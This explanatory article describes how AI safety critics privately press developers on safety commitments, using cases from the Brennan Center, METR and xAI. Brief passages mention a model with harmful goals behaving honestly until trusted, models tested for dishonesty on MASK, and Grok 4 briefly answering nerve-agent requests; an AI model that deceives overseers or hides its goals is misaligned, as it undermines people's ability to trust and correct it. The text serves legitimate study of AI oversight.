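# Private engagement between AI developers and external critics over safety commitments

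## What private engagement is and who takes part

Private engagement is non-public communication in which an outside critic asks a company to change, promise or disclose something. In AI, the companies are mostly developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, though smaller firms that build products on those models also receive such requests. The critics are campaign groups, watchdogs, researchers and evaluators who think the technology could do serious harm and that the developers are not doing enough about it. They email companies, send them questionnaires, show them unpublished drafts and meet with them privately.

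An external critic here means someone whom the company does not employ and who is free to criticise it. The action the critic requests is called the ask. Most asks are for either a safety commitment or a disclosure. A safety commitment is a company's stated promise to do, or refrain from doing, something that bears on the risks of its AI systems. A disclosure is the publication of facts or documents that the company had kept internal. It can be hard to tell in advance which of the two an ask is for. In 2024 the campaign group The Midas Project asked Cognition, a start-up that makes an autonomous coding agent called Devin, to release a policy on evaluating its product for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not tell whether this was an ask for the disclosure of an existing policy or for a commitment to a new one.

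AI Lab Watch, a one-person monitoring project, urged developers to explain their plans for various situations but to keep those plans distinct from binding promises. It also recommended conditional commitments, such as promising to take a burdensome precaution if every other leading developer gives assurance of doing the same. A critic who wants a promise that will hold later therefore has to settle whether it is binding and what conditions it carries, as well as what it covers.

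### Neighbouring activities

Lobbying usually means trying to influence governments, for example by asking a legislator to require safety reports. Asking a developer to publish them voluntarily is engagement with the company. The term "lobbying" is used loosely, however, and the AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, described a "lobbying campaign" whose targets were technology firms.

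Paid consultancy differs from private engagement in who controls the work. A client chooses the consultant's question, pays for the answer and can usually keep it private, whereas external critics choose their own questions and can make their complaints public. Some arrangements fall between the two. For example, Anthropic lists research partnerships with academics in its public account of its safety practices, and adds that it may fund third-party evaluations. An evaluator funded this way may still be honest and even severe, but a reader would want to know about the funding.

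A whistleblower is an insider, such as an engineer who learns of a danger through work and risks the job by taking evidence of it to a regulator or journalist. An outside group that asks the engineer's employer to publish its rules on reporting danger has less to lose and usually knows much less. The two activities can overlap when staff brief outside critics or when critics ask for better protection of staff.

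A public campaign is also distinct from private engagement, although it often follows failed private talks. The Midas Project, for example, emailed Cognition and launched a petition after getting no reply.

### The participants

The Midas Project is one of the more adversarial critics. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, came from The Humane League, one of the animal-welfare groups that pushed American food companies into promising to stop buying eggs from caged hens. He set out to use the same method on AI developers, combining private requests with a credible threat of embarrassment. In a funding appeal from late 2024, The Midas Project reported one full-time employee, about $50,000 in the bank and less than $25,000 spent since the summer. Johnston wrote there that institutional funders found the work hard to support because its adversarial nature brought reputational and legal risk.

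Specialist non-profits press AI companies on a single subject. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, began in early 2024 under the name OAISIS. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, both former technology entrepreneurs, lead it, and an established German non-profit, Whistleblower Netzwerk, hosts it. AIWI mainly helps people inside AI companies raise concerns safely and legally, and it has also asked the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

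Independent researchers can take part with almost no organisation behind them. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, which scored developers on safety and kept a list of their commitments. Stein-Perlman's archive includes close readings of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revised safety policies and a July 2024 offer of safety consultations for employees of AI companies. The project depended on one person's time and has gone unmaintained since September 2025, the date of the newest issue in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* listing. A company may be able to avoid engaging with such a critic without ever refusing, by waiting until the critic stops.

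Evaluators test models, which requires access that only the developer can grant. The best-known is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it accepts large amounts of free model usage from developers, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Because developers don't pay it, METR counts as a critic rather than a consultant. But it still depends on them for access, and it has described how that dependence affects its judgement, as the last part of this section explains.

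On the company side, lawyers and policy executives are often the people with authority to talk about promises. When the British government announced a set of industry promises in 2024, the people who spoke for the companies included the general counsels of Google DeepMind and Amazon and the heads of global affairs at Anthropic and Meta. Other staff can start a conversation, however. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mentions an exercise, initiated by a member of Anthropic's staff, in which METR tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company. A sympathetic researcher can help a critic make contact with the company without being able to commit it to anything.

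### The promises that asks refer to

When critics ask an AI company for something, they usually refer to a promise it has already made, either in its own safety framework or at a government's request.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its core as "if-then commitments". The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply stronger protections, such as limits on release or tighter security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters of the trained system). The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety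 Policies* (2025). Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Critics have plenty to ask about these frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They estimated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the current median. They also found many passages too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept its word. Some of what these frameworks cover is now required by law, and Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53 and other legal requirements.

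The first large set of government-brokered commitments, meaning voluntary promises that companies make at a government's request, came in July 2023. The text is in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises:

- to test their systems for security before release, partly through independent experts;
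- to share information on managing risks with one another, governments, civil society and academia;
- to protect unreleased model weights against theft, including theft by insiders;
- to make it easy for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
- to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
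- to prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and loss of privacy;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made the same promises that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The commitments set no deadlines and do not specify how much testing is enough, who counts as an independent expert or what a public report must contain. A critic can therefore cite a promise the company has made and ask what it means in practice.

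Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, made more specific commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each framework to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how the company chose them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasized that last promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that compliance with such voluntary promises has been uneven.

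Two clauses near the end of the Seoul text matter most for private engagement. The first commits companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company can cite that exception to refuse a disclosure. The second commits companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as civil society and academics take part in assessing risks and checking adherence to the framework. This does not oblige a company to involve outsiders, but a critic can fairly ask for the explanation. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text includes a commitment to publish a whistleblowing policy, so a critic who wants one has to argue for it on other grounds.

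### Why both sides keep exchanges private

The most respectable reason for keeping engagement private is candour. People will more readily describe a half-finished safeguard or admit to a gap if the admission will not appear in the press the next morning. METR's 2026 assessment shows how much access confidentiality can secure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. Each company could then decide which of its non-public facts METR could publish. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames even when everyone in the conversation knows which model is meant, and they may use only public information when commenting on developers. Confidentiality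 also protects insiders who seek advice from critics. AIWI, for example, promises to take no action without the consent of those who confide in it.

Trade secrets are the reason companies can state most easily. Transformer reported that executives fear giving staff licence to release them in the name of whistleblowing. The worry is plausible for model weights, training methods and unreleased products, but much weaker for some of the documents critics request. AIWI argues that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets that could give a competitor an advantage. AIWI is a party to that dispute, but companies in other industries publish such policies, which supports its case.

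Both sides also face legal risks. A company's written answer about its safety practices could become evidence if a regulator or plaintiff later alleged that the company had misled the public, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer a phone call or no reply. On the critics' side, Koch told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. OpenAI served subpoenas on non-profit critics, which Johnston discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*.

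Companies may also prefer private engagement because they don't want to appear to yield. A company that visibly gives in to one campaigner may expect more campaigns, and a change looks better as the company's own idea. Few companies would admit to this motive, so the evidence for it is indirect. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and Transformer's reporter wondered how much of the policy was public relations. When Anthropic was about to publish its own, Koch praised it for acting without direct pressure from regulators or a public scandal. Such praise is useful to a company, so a critic who hopes for further concessions has reason to offer it. Critics also have to consider how private engagement looks, since supporters may take a long series of friendly, unexplained meetings as a sign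 that the company has co-opted them.

### What outsiders can see

This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether private engagement works. Outsiders see only the exchanges that one of the parties chose to publish, and these are not a random sample. Critics who win a concession want to announce it, and those who give up on talks and go public will cite unanswered emails as evidence against the company. But when a company listens politely and does nothing, the critic may stay quiet in the hope of a better answer later, and the company has no reason to mention the exchange.

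A hypothetical example illustrates how large the distortion could be. Suppose critics make twenty private requests, of which four succeed, two end in an open quarrel and fourteen fail quietly. If the public learns of three successes, both quarrels and one quiet failure, half of the visible cases are successes, although the true rate is one in five. Nobody knows the real figures for AI companies. Some successes also stay hidden, because a company may adopt a suggestion without crediting the person who made it. The visible cases therefore probably overstate the success rate, but by an unknown amount.

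The cases already mentioned show these gaps. Koch would not name the company behind the cease-and-desist letter because he was still trying to work with it behind the scenes. METR described its own omissions. It let every participant in its 2026 assessment leave silently at any point before approving non-public information for publication, so a company could have withdrawn without any public record of it. Participants could remove non-public details, and METR flagged a removal only if it judged the detail highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had influenced such decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.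 Even so, a reader cannot infer from METR's silence about a company that there was nothing to report. In its confidentiality rules, METR warns staff against even confirming that they lack access to a model, because if they denied having access to one model, refusing to comment on another would suggest that they had access to it.

Failures sometimes become public, but the circumstances tend to be unusual. In its 2024 funding appeal, The Midas Project told donors that it did not have a strong record on its key goals. Its campaign against Cognition had produced an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers, but not the evaluations of dangerous capabilities that the group had asked for.

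## How a private exchange runs, from first contact to outcome

Few private exchanges leave a complete public record, but one about election deepfakes did. At a security conference in Munich in February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord with eight commitments on deceptive AI-generated election content. These included developing tools such as watermarks, assessing their models for election risks and telling the public what they were doing. That December, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to the signatories to ask how they had kept these commitments. It published its findings in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) and released the redacted emails in a file that opens with a January 2025 reply from Ellen Schrantz of Amazon. Election deepfakes are a less serious subject than catastrophic risk,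 but a critic asking about either would go through much the same steps.

### First contact

A critic first needs to find someone who can answer, or who knows who can. Press offices are easy to find but exist to protect the company's reputation, while policy and safety staff are more likely to know the facts. The Brennan Center wrote to general press addresses at Amazon, Arm and Palantir, and to named officials at Microsoft, LG AI Research and the security software company Gen. A press address can still lead to the right person, as it did at Palantir, where the director of privacy and civil liberties replied. At Amazon, the employee who first handled the request went on leave, and a week after the deadline a colleague explained that staff absences had delayed the answer. Writing to two people would reduce that risk. We can't tell from the emails whether named officials answer more often, because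 the Brennan Center published only the exchanges in which a company replied.

Abdiaziz Ahmed, writing for the Brennan Center, sent nearly the same opening letter to every company. He named the agreements the company had signed and listed the progress statements he had already found, so the company didn't need to resend them. For Inflection, a chatbot developer, he wrote "No materials found", which also let the company see how its record would look if it didn't reply. Ahmed asked each company for a written account of specific actions, organized by numbered commitment, with links to public evidence. He set a mid-January deadline and said the Brennan Center would publish a report on all the signatories in February.

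### Agreeing what may be quoted

The two sides should agree on confidentiality before the company reveals anything, because a critic who has already heard something can't easily promise to ignore it. The usual arrangements restrict the critic in different ways.

| Arrangement | What the critic may say later | What the critic may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Off the record | Usually nothing from the conversation, unless the critic also learns it elsewhere | What the company's representative said, or that he or she said it |
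| Chatham House rule | What people said at the meeting | Who said it, whom they work for or who else attended |
| Embargo | Everything, with names, after an agreed time | Anything before that time |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Whatever the contract does not cover | Whatever it does cover, sometimes including the fact that talks took place |

"Off the record" has no fixed meaning. Some people use it to mean the critic may publish the information without naming its source, so it helps to spell out the terms in a sentence. The Chatham House rule works well for a meeting of several companies but gives little protection in a conversation with one, since a fact only that company could know will identify it. An embargo only delays publication, which can give a company time to fix a flaw before outsiders learn of it.

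These three arrangements depend mostly on trust, and a critic who breaks one may lose access. But a non-disclosure agreement is a contract, so the company can sue a critic who breaks it. Before signing one, a critic would want to know how long it lasts and whether it also forbids criticism. The agreement should leave the critic free to use facts already known from other sources and to report dangers to a regulator.

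Ahmed's letter set no terms for quotation, and companies dealt with this differently. Ana Guillen of Stability AI, which makes image generators, told him that her answer was ready but asked for a short call first to provide "off record context". They spoke the next day, and she sent the written answer that afternoon. The published emails include the answer but not what she said on the phone, so a reader can't tell whether the call affected the Brennan Center's judgement. Arm, a chip designer, sent a statement in an email that ended with an automatic confidentiality notice. The Brennan Center published both. A notice that one side attaches to its own email is not usually an agreement, and Arm had written the statement for a public report. If the statement had been more sensitive, the notice could have led to a dispute over whether it could be published.

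### Wording the ask

Johnston, of The Midas Project, learned the importance of wording in his earlier animal-welfare work. He found that food companies would readily say they cared about animals and would strive to give them happy, healthy lives. They were much more reluctant to promise to meet the cage-free guidelines of United Egg Producers, an industry body, because they could be held liable for breaking a specific promise. Johnston worried that the promises available from AI companies, including those made to the White House in 2023, were mostly vague.

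A vague AI safety ask might read:

> Will you commit to testing your most advanced models rigorously, and to working with independent experts where appropriate?

A checkable one might read:

> Will you commit on your website, by 31 March 2027, to publishing a test report for each new model no later than the day you first offer it to the public? Each report should give the results of your tests for help with making biological weapons, name an outside organisation that reviewed them, and say whether you could veto its findings. You may leave out details that would be dangerous to publish.

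A company could agree to the vague version and change nothing, since it would decide for itself which models are advanced and when experts are appropriate. An outsider could check the second promise on release day by looking at the company's website. The company might still call a new model an update or choose an undemanding reviewer, so a careful critic would also define what counts as a new model and who qualifies as a reviewer. But each added detail gives the company's lawyers another reason to refuse, so a critic who insists on checkable promises will probably get fewer promises.

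In some areas nobody has yet written a standard that a critic could cite. Animal campaigners faced this problem when they wanted farms to use slower-growing chickens but didn't know which breeds were best. They asked companies to commit to using whichever breeds a named certifier approved after finishing its research. Johnston wanted a similar body for AI, so that developers could promise in advance to run whichever safety tests it approved.

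The wording of a question also affects how much a critic learns. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers US government technology, asked sixteen companies whether they planned to stick to their White House commitments. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while Inflection replied that its commitments remained in place. When Ahmed asked Inflection what specific actions it had taken under each commitment, the company sent several pages and admitted that it had no formal watermarking system yet. Inflection also had about a month to answer Ahmed, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) concluded that companies should disclose how they meet such promises without being asked, and in a form outsiders can verify.

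Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company has kept a safety promise even when the promise does little for safety. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety framework in which it promised to deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50 percent on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it towards a particular conclusion. A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 percent. The precise threshold made the breach detectable, and Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch pointed it out in a coda to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). xAI had argued that the result was not a serious concern in a model meant for coding, but its rule had no exception for coding models. Stein-Perlman's larger objection was that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment,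 since a model with harmful goals could behave honestly until people trusted it. By his argument, xAI could have kept its promise without making its models much safer.

He also criticised xAI's claim that its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, and suggested how the company could support the claim. It could let an auditor comment publicly, publish the results of break-in tests with sensitive details removed, or at least outline its reasoning. Offering these options makes it harder for a company to refuse the whole request by citing secrecy.

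### Deadlines and reminders

Ahmed gave the deadline as "Monday, January 16th", but 16 January 2025 was a Thursday. Four companies asked him which day he meant. He gave Stability AI and Microsoft until the following Monday, and both replied a day or two after that. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had replied on the day it received the letter, mainly by pointing to an existing update. Six companies replied by 16 January and at least five replied later. Amazon replied on 28 January, after Ahmed had reminded the company that his team was finalising the report.

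The Brennan Center rated the late answers from accord signatories along with the rest. Publication was still weeks away, so accepting them caused little trouble and brought in more evidence. A critic planning to publish the next morning could not do this, and if a critic always grants extensions, companies may stop taking the deadlines seriously.

### What the companies told the Brennan Center

The Brennan Center reported that it had asked all 27 signatories of the elections accord and that twelve companies had responded. However, one of the twelve published replies is from Palantir, which had signed the White House commitments but not the accord. The eleven accord signatories that replied directly were Amazon, Arm, ElevenLabs, Gen, Google, Inflection, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and TikTok. Microsoft also answered for its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub, which had signed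 separately. In its company ratings, the Brennan Center (2025) recorded no submission from thirteen others, including Adobe, Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Snap and X. The remaining signatory, True Media, had shut down two days before the deadline.

The answers varied widely in detail. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of leading American politicians in the month before the 2024 election. Stability AI gave the date it banned the use of its models for disinformation. Arm sent a single paragraph without figures. Some of the numbers were less informative than they looked. TikTok wrote that it had removed over 97 percent of videos that broke its integrity and authenticity policies before anyone reported them, but the figure was not limited to AI fakes, so it did not show how well TikTok caught them.

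Ahmed's request caused some of the vagueness. It asked companies that signed both the White House commitments and the elections accord about all sixteen promises at once. Inflection arranged its whole answer under the White House headings. The Brennan Center then rated companies only on the accord, and marked Inflection down on several points for not describing work specific to elections. Separate letters might have produced a more useful answer.

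The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates each commitment as met, partially met or not met. Staff accepted the companies' claims as true and compared them with the accord's examples of suitable action. They rated the replies to Ahmed and two earlier sets of statements, one sent to Senator Mark Warner in 2024 and the other published on the accord's website. Each company's final score combined its best ratings from all three. A "met" rating therefore shows that a company described enough relevant activity, but not that the activity happened or worked.

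Even on these generous terms, the companies addressed an average of only 66.4 percent of the commitments across the three opportunities. About 85 percent of the companies gave Senator Warner some information, but fewer than half answered the Brennan Center. Warner's position as chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee may explain much of the gap, though some companies may also have felt they had already answered the question.

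The Brennan Center concluded that some companies had shown evidence of action, but that patchy reporting and the lack of independent checks made real progress hard to assess. It called for enforceable regulation, and for any future accord to include detailed reporting rules and independent audits funded jointly by the signatories. This was close to its original position, as it had already criticised the accord for vague, voluntary pledges with no duty to report and no benchmarks. The correspondence gave it better evidence for that view and produced some new disclosures, though Google and ElevenLabs mostly referred to earlier updates when they answered about elections.

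### The right of reply

Right of reply is the practice of showing criticism to the company concerned before publishing it, so that the company can correct errors or respond. The company can also supply missing context and prepare its public response, and it may fix the problem before anyone reads about it. The critic can catch mistakes that could discredit the work or lead to a libel claim, and may get a statement on the record. If the company doesn't answer, the critic can truthfully report that the company had the opportunity.

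Advance notice can hurt the critic because it gives the company time to announce its own version first or to send a legal threat, and the company may ask for one extension after another. A critic can set a date after which they will publish regardless, which makes clear that the company has a right to reply but not to approve what is published.

Ahmed's letter gave companies only part of this opportunity, because he told them what evidence the Brennan Center had but not what it had concluded. For example, Microsoft said it was answering on GitHub's behalf, but the Brennan Center counted information for GitHub only where Microsoft mentioned it by name, and rated that reply "not met" on all eight commitments. If Microsoft had seen the draft rating, it could have said which of its measures applied to GitHub.

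### Agreement, silence or escalation

If the company agrees, the critic still needs the promise in writing, with a date, and made public. Inflection told Ahmed that it planned to publish regular reports on its systems' capabilities and limitations, but it gave no date, so it would be hard to say when the company had failed to carry out the plan. Few people would have known about the plan if the emails had not been published.

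Many exchanges end without an answer. The letter may have gone to the wrong person, staff may still be discussing it, or lawyers may have advised against replying. The Brennan Center grouped companies that sent no information with those that had made no progress, and missing reports accounted for 65.5 percent of its "not met" ratings. The penalty was reasonable because the companies had promised transparency, but it is little evidence of their conduct. Meta sent Ahmed nothing and was still rated as having met six commitments and partially met two, because it had described its work elsewhere. Zefr, an advertising technology company, received eight "not met" ratings, but Warner's office had never contacted it, and it may have done useful work that it told nobody about. Critics who report silence should therefore state what they asked for, who received the request and how long the recipient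 had to answer.

Some of this information is missing for Stein-Perlman's criticism of xAI. He republished his post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, on his newsletter in September 2025 and wrote in it that the company had not replied. He did not say whether he had contacted xAI before publication, so he may have meant only that it had made no public response. xAI also made some changes without explanation. He noticed that it had removed the name of the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, from its account of outside tests without updating the date on the document. He also found that its Grok 4 model had begun to refuse a request for nerve agent instructions that it had answered a week earlier. The post can't have caused that change, because he described it in the post itself.

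Critics who get no answer can take the matter to the press, regulators or the courts. The Information, a technology news site, reported the Grok Code Fast 1 breach shortly after California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. Stein-Perlman told the site that xAI was violating its policy and trying to do so quietly. On 30 December, xAI updated its framework and stated that it complied with the California law (xAI, 2025). It issued another version dated 30 June (xAI, 2026). The law gave xAI a reason to revise its framework even if no one at the company had read Stein-Perlman's post.

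## What gives a critic leverage in private talks

A critic's leverage is what a company stands to lose by refusing a request, or to gain by granting it. A campaign group with one employee can do little damage to an AI developer on its own, so its leverage depends on how other people might react. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, traced the influence of activists in general to the possibility that the public will support their cause. Even in private talks, a company has to consider the customers, staff, journalists and officials who might take the critic's side.

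Baron also distinguished three motives a company may have for making a change that an activist wants. The change may be profitable anyway, the company's leaders may think it right, or they may fear the activist. Outsiders see the same change in each case, so the change alone doesn't show that the critic had leverage.

### When a company gives in

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, working paper 2005, journal version 2007) presents a simple model of a campaign in which an activist makes a demand, promises a reward if the company meets it and threatens harm if the company refuses. The reward might be public praise or a believable promise to leave the company alone. The harm might be a boycott, bad press, trouble recruiting students or unwelcome interest from politicians. The company gives in if meeting the demand would cost it no more than the reward and the harm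 combined.

A company may doubt that the activist can deliver either. Baron and Diermeier deal with one such doubt in a note, where they multiply the reward and the harm by the chance that the activist can raise enough money. If we leave out the reward, and let the chance cover other doubts such as whether the press will care, a company concedes when

c < p × h

where c is the cost of conceding, p is the chance that a campaign succeeds and h is the harm it would do. (Baron and Diermeier use some of these letters differently.)

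In their basic model, a company that concedes changes its practices at once. But many AI safety asks are for promises about future conduct, which a company can break. The same reasoning gives a second condition, which is an addition to their model. A company keeps a promise when

cost of keeping it < q × r

where q is the chance that someone discovers a breach and r is the loss that would follow.

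### A worked example

Suppose a critic asks a developer to test every new model for a particular danger before release (the figures here are invented). The company thinks a campaign would have a 30% chance of succeeding and would cost it $10 million if it did, so avoiding the campaign is worth $3 million. The tests would cost $2 million. If other campaigners saw the company yield, they would consider it an easy target, which the company expects would cost it another $2 million.

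Granting the demand would therefore cost the company $4 million in public but only $2 million in private, so the company grants it only in private.

Whether a company runs the tests it promised depends on who knows about the promise. Suppose dropping the tests would save the company $2 million, and a discovered breach would cost it $10 million. If only the critic knows about the promise, the chance of discovery might be 0.1. The expected loss is then $1 million, which is less than the saving, so the company drops the tests. If the company has published the promise, its staff, rivals and journalists can all check, and the chance might be 0.6. The expected loss is then $6 million, so the company runs the tests.

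| How the critic proceeds | Cost of conceding | Value of avoiding a campaign | Expected loss from a breach | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands the tests in public | $4m | $3m | $6m | Refuses |
| Asks in private, and the promise stays secret | $2m | $3m | $1m | Agrees, then breaks the promise |
| Asks in private, and the company publishes the promise as its own decision | $2m | $3m | $6m | Agrees and keeps the promise |

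With these numbers, the company grants a private request if p is above 0.2 but a public one only if p is above 0.4. Asking privately therefore makes a difference only for critics whose threat is moderately credible, with p between 0.2 and 0.4. The company refuses weaker critics either way, and it would grant stronger critics' requests even if they asked publicly.

Secret promises are also easier to obtain than the table suggests. A company that already expects to break its promise counts only the $1 million it expects to lose from being found out, not the $2 million for testing. A critic who gets a secret promise surprisingly easily therefore has some reason to doubt it.

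Publishing the promise as the company's own decision works only if people believe that it was, so a critic who plans to announce a victory can't offer these terms. In the example, conceding costs the company $2 million and avoiding the campaign is worth $3 million, which leaves a gain of $1 million. If outsiders are more likely than not to work out that the company yielded, the expected cost of looking weak exceeds that gain and the company refuses.

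### Threats and the promise to stop

A threat can work without the activist carrying it out. Baron and Diermeier describe how the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, prepared a campaign to stop the home improvement chain Lowe's from selling wood from old-growth forests. The group designed advertisements for the chain's customers. Many of these customers were women, whom the group had found more sympathetic to its cause. Lowe's agreed before any of the advertisements ran. It had just seen its larger rival, Home Depot, give in to the same group, which probably made the threat easier to believe.

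A critic's leverage also depends on its budget. The Rainforest Action Network expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. The Midas Project had spent less than $25,000 in its first months. An AI company comparing the two would reasonably assign the smaller group a much lower p.

A critic also has to convince the company that conceding will end the matter. In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists make larger demands of companies that seem likely to give in, which gives companies a reason to act tough. A private deal hides a concession from other campaigners, but the critic who won it could still return with a bigger demand. If the company expects this, it may prefer to fight from the start. In the model, a responsive company concedes immediately only if the activist can credibly promise not to exploit a victory. A critic therefore benefits from a record of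 stopping once its demands are met, though this can't bind other groups.

The model is simpler than most private talks because the company can only accept or reject a fixed demand. Real companies can also offer half of what the critic wants, or something else. Baron and Diermeier allow for companies that refuse on principle, whatever the consequences. They also let companies lower the campaign's chance of success by resisting it, for example by reassuring customers. A private warning gives a company more time to resist.

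### Sources of leverage over AI developers

AI developers depend on researchers and engineers whom their rivals would like to hire. When The Midas Project announced its first campaign in 2024, a reader suggested that AI companies probably worry more than food companies about regulation and losing employees, and less about their public image. The reader recommended aiming the campaign more at employees, policymakers and investors than at the public. Johnston welcomed the advice about employees, but he later told potential donors that adversarial work could polarise staff at AI companies and turn them against safety concerns, in which case a campaign would strengthen the company's position.

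There is some evidence that AI staff will act on their fears. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) mentions a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". However, a general fear of AI doesn't give a critic leverage over a specific request unless the company believes that granting the request would help it keep or attract people it needs.

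Regulators can affect both conditions. A critic who might interest an official in a company's conduct can threaten more harm than one who can only write a blog post. Official attention can also raise the penalty for breaking a promise. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that would have outside auditors assess their internal safety controls. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes an argument that such public commitments could allow the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to punish companies that break them. This would increase r, and perhaps also q if the agency investigated.

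The same legal risk can make companies less willing to promise anything. Suppose the company in the example sees a one in ten chance of breaking its promise by accident and paying a $20 million penalty. That raises the cost of agreeing from $2 million to $4 million, so the company refuses even in private. A critic could reduce this cost by accepting a clause that lets the company correct honest mistakes, but the company might then pass off deliberate breaches as mistakes.

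Some critics can offer a company help as well as threaten it. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a paper on how activists and companies bargain, lists expertise as one source of power for groups that cooperate with companies. For example, the World Wildlife Fund picks a single company in an industry for its Climate Savers programme and shares its experience with that company. The Environmental Defense Fund began working with Walmart in 2005 and opened an office in the company's home town two years later.

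AI developers need this kind of help less, because they employ many of the people who know most about their models. A critic may still know a specialised field better, such as biosecurity or employment law. An independent evaluator can also offer a judgement that outsiders will believe, which a company can't produce itself. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would embed external evaluators with "employee-like access". This suggests they saw some value in outside scrutiny. They may have wanted to find their own mistakes, reassure the government or head off stricter rules, and these motives would give evaluators different amounts of leverage. A company that only wanted to reassure others would have little reason to choose a demanding evaluator.

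Critics can easily give public praise, but it may not be worth much. The Rainforest Action Network didn't believe its praise would help a company, and Baron and Diermeier suggest that weak rewards are one reason campaigns rely heavily on threats. Praise probably means more to an AI company that wants to attract safety-minded staff or customers. It would also mean more from a critic who has often withheld it.

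Giving the company all the credit can make it harder for a critic to raise money. Baron and Diermeier point out that donors support activists partly for what they accomplish, and that carrying out threats attracts press coverage, which helps with fundraising. A critic who lets a company present a concession as its own idea gives up both benefits. Donors could accept confidential reports of a group's achievements, but they would have trouble checking them.

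Business customers may be the most promising source of leverage over companies the public has never heard of. They were also central to a debate about whether animal campaigners' methods would work on AI companies.

### The animal-welfare precedent

Animal-welfare groups have won far more corporate promises than AI campaigners have. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds such groups, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies on farm animals in the decade to about 2023. By then, almost 1,000 companies had kept a promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. They were 88 percent of the companies whose deadlines had passed by the end of the previous year, so roughly 130 had missed theirs. Three quarters of the world's largest food companies were publishing progress reports.

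Those figures come from a supporter of the campaigns, and they don't show how many companies would have changed without pressure. During the same period, California and several other American states passed laws against selling eggs from caged hens, which gave national chains another reason to switch. The 88 percent figure may also overstate how many of the remaining promises will be kept, since companies that expected an easy transition could have chosen earlier deadlines. In 2024, The Midas Project said it was still an open question how fully the promises would eventually be kept.

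Even so, conditions favored keeping the promises. Each company had named a date and a specific change, and a website called Chicken Watch listed the commitments, so q, as defined in the worked example, was high.

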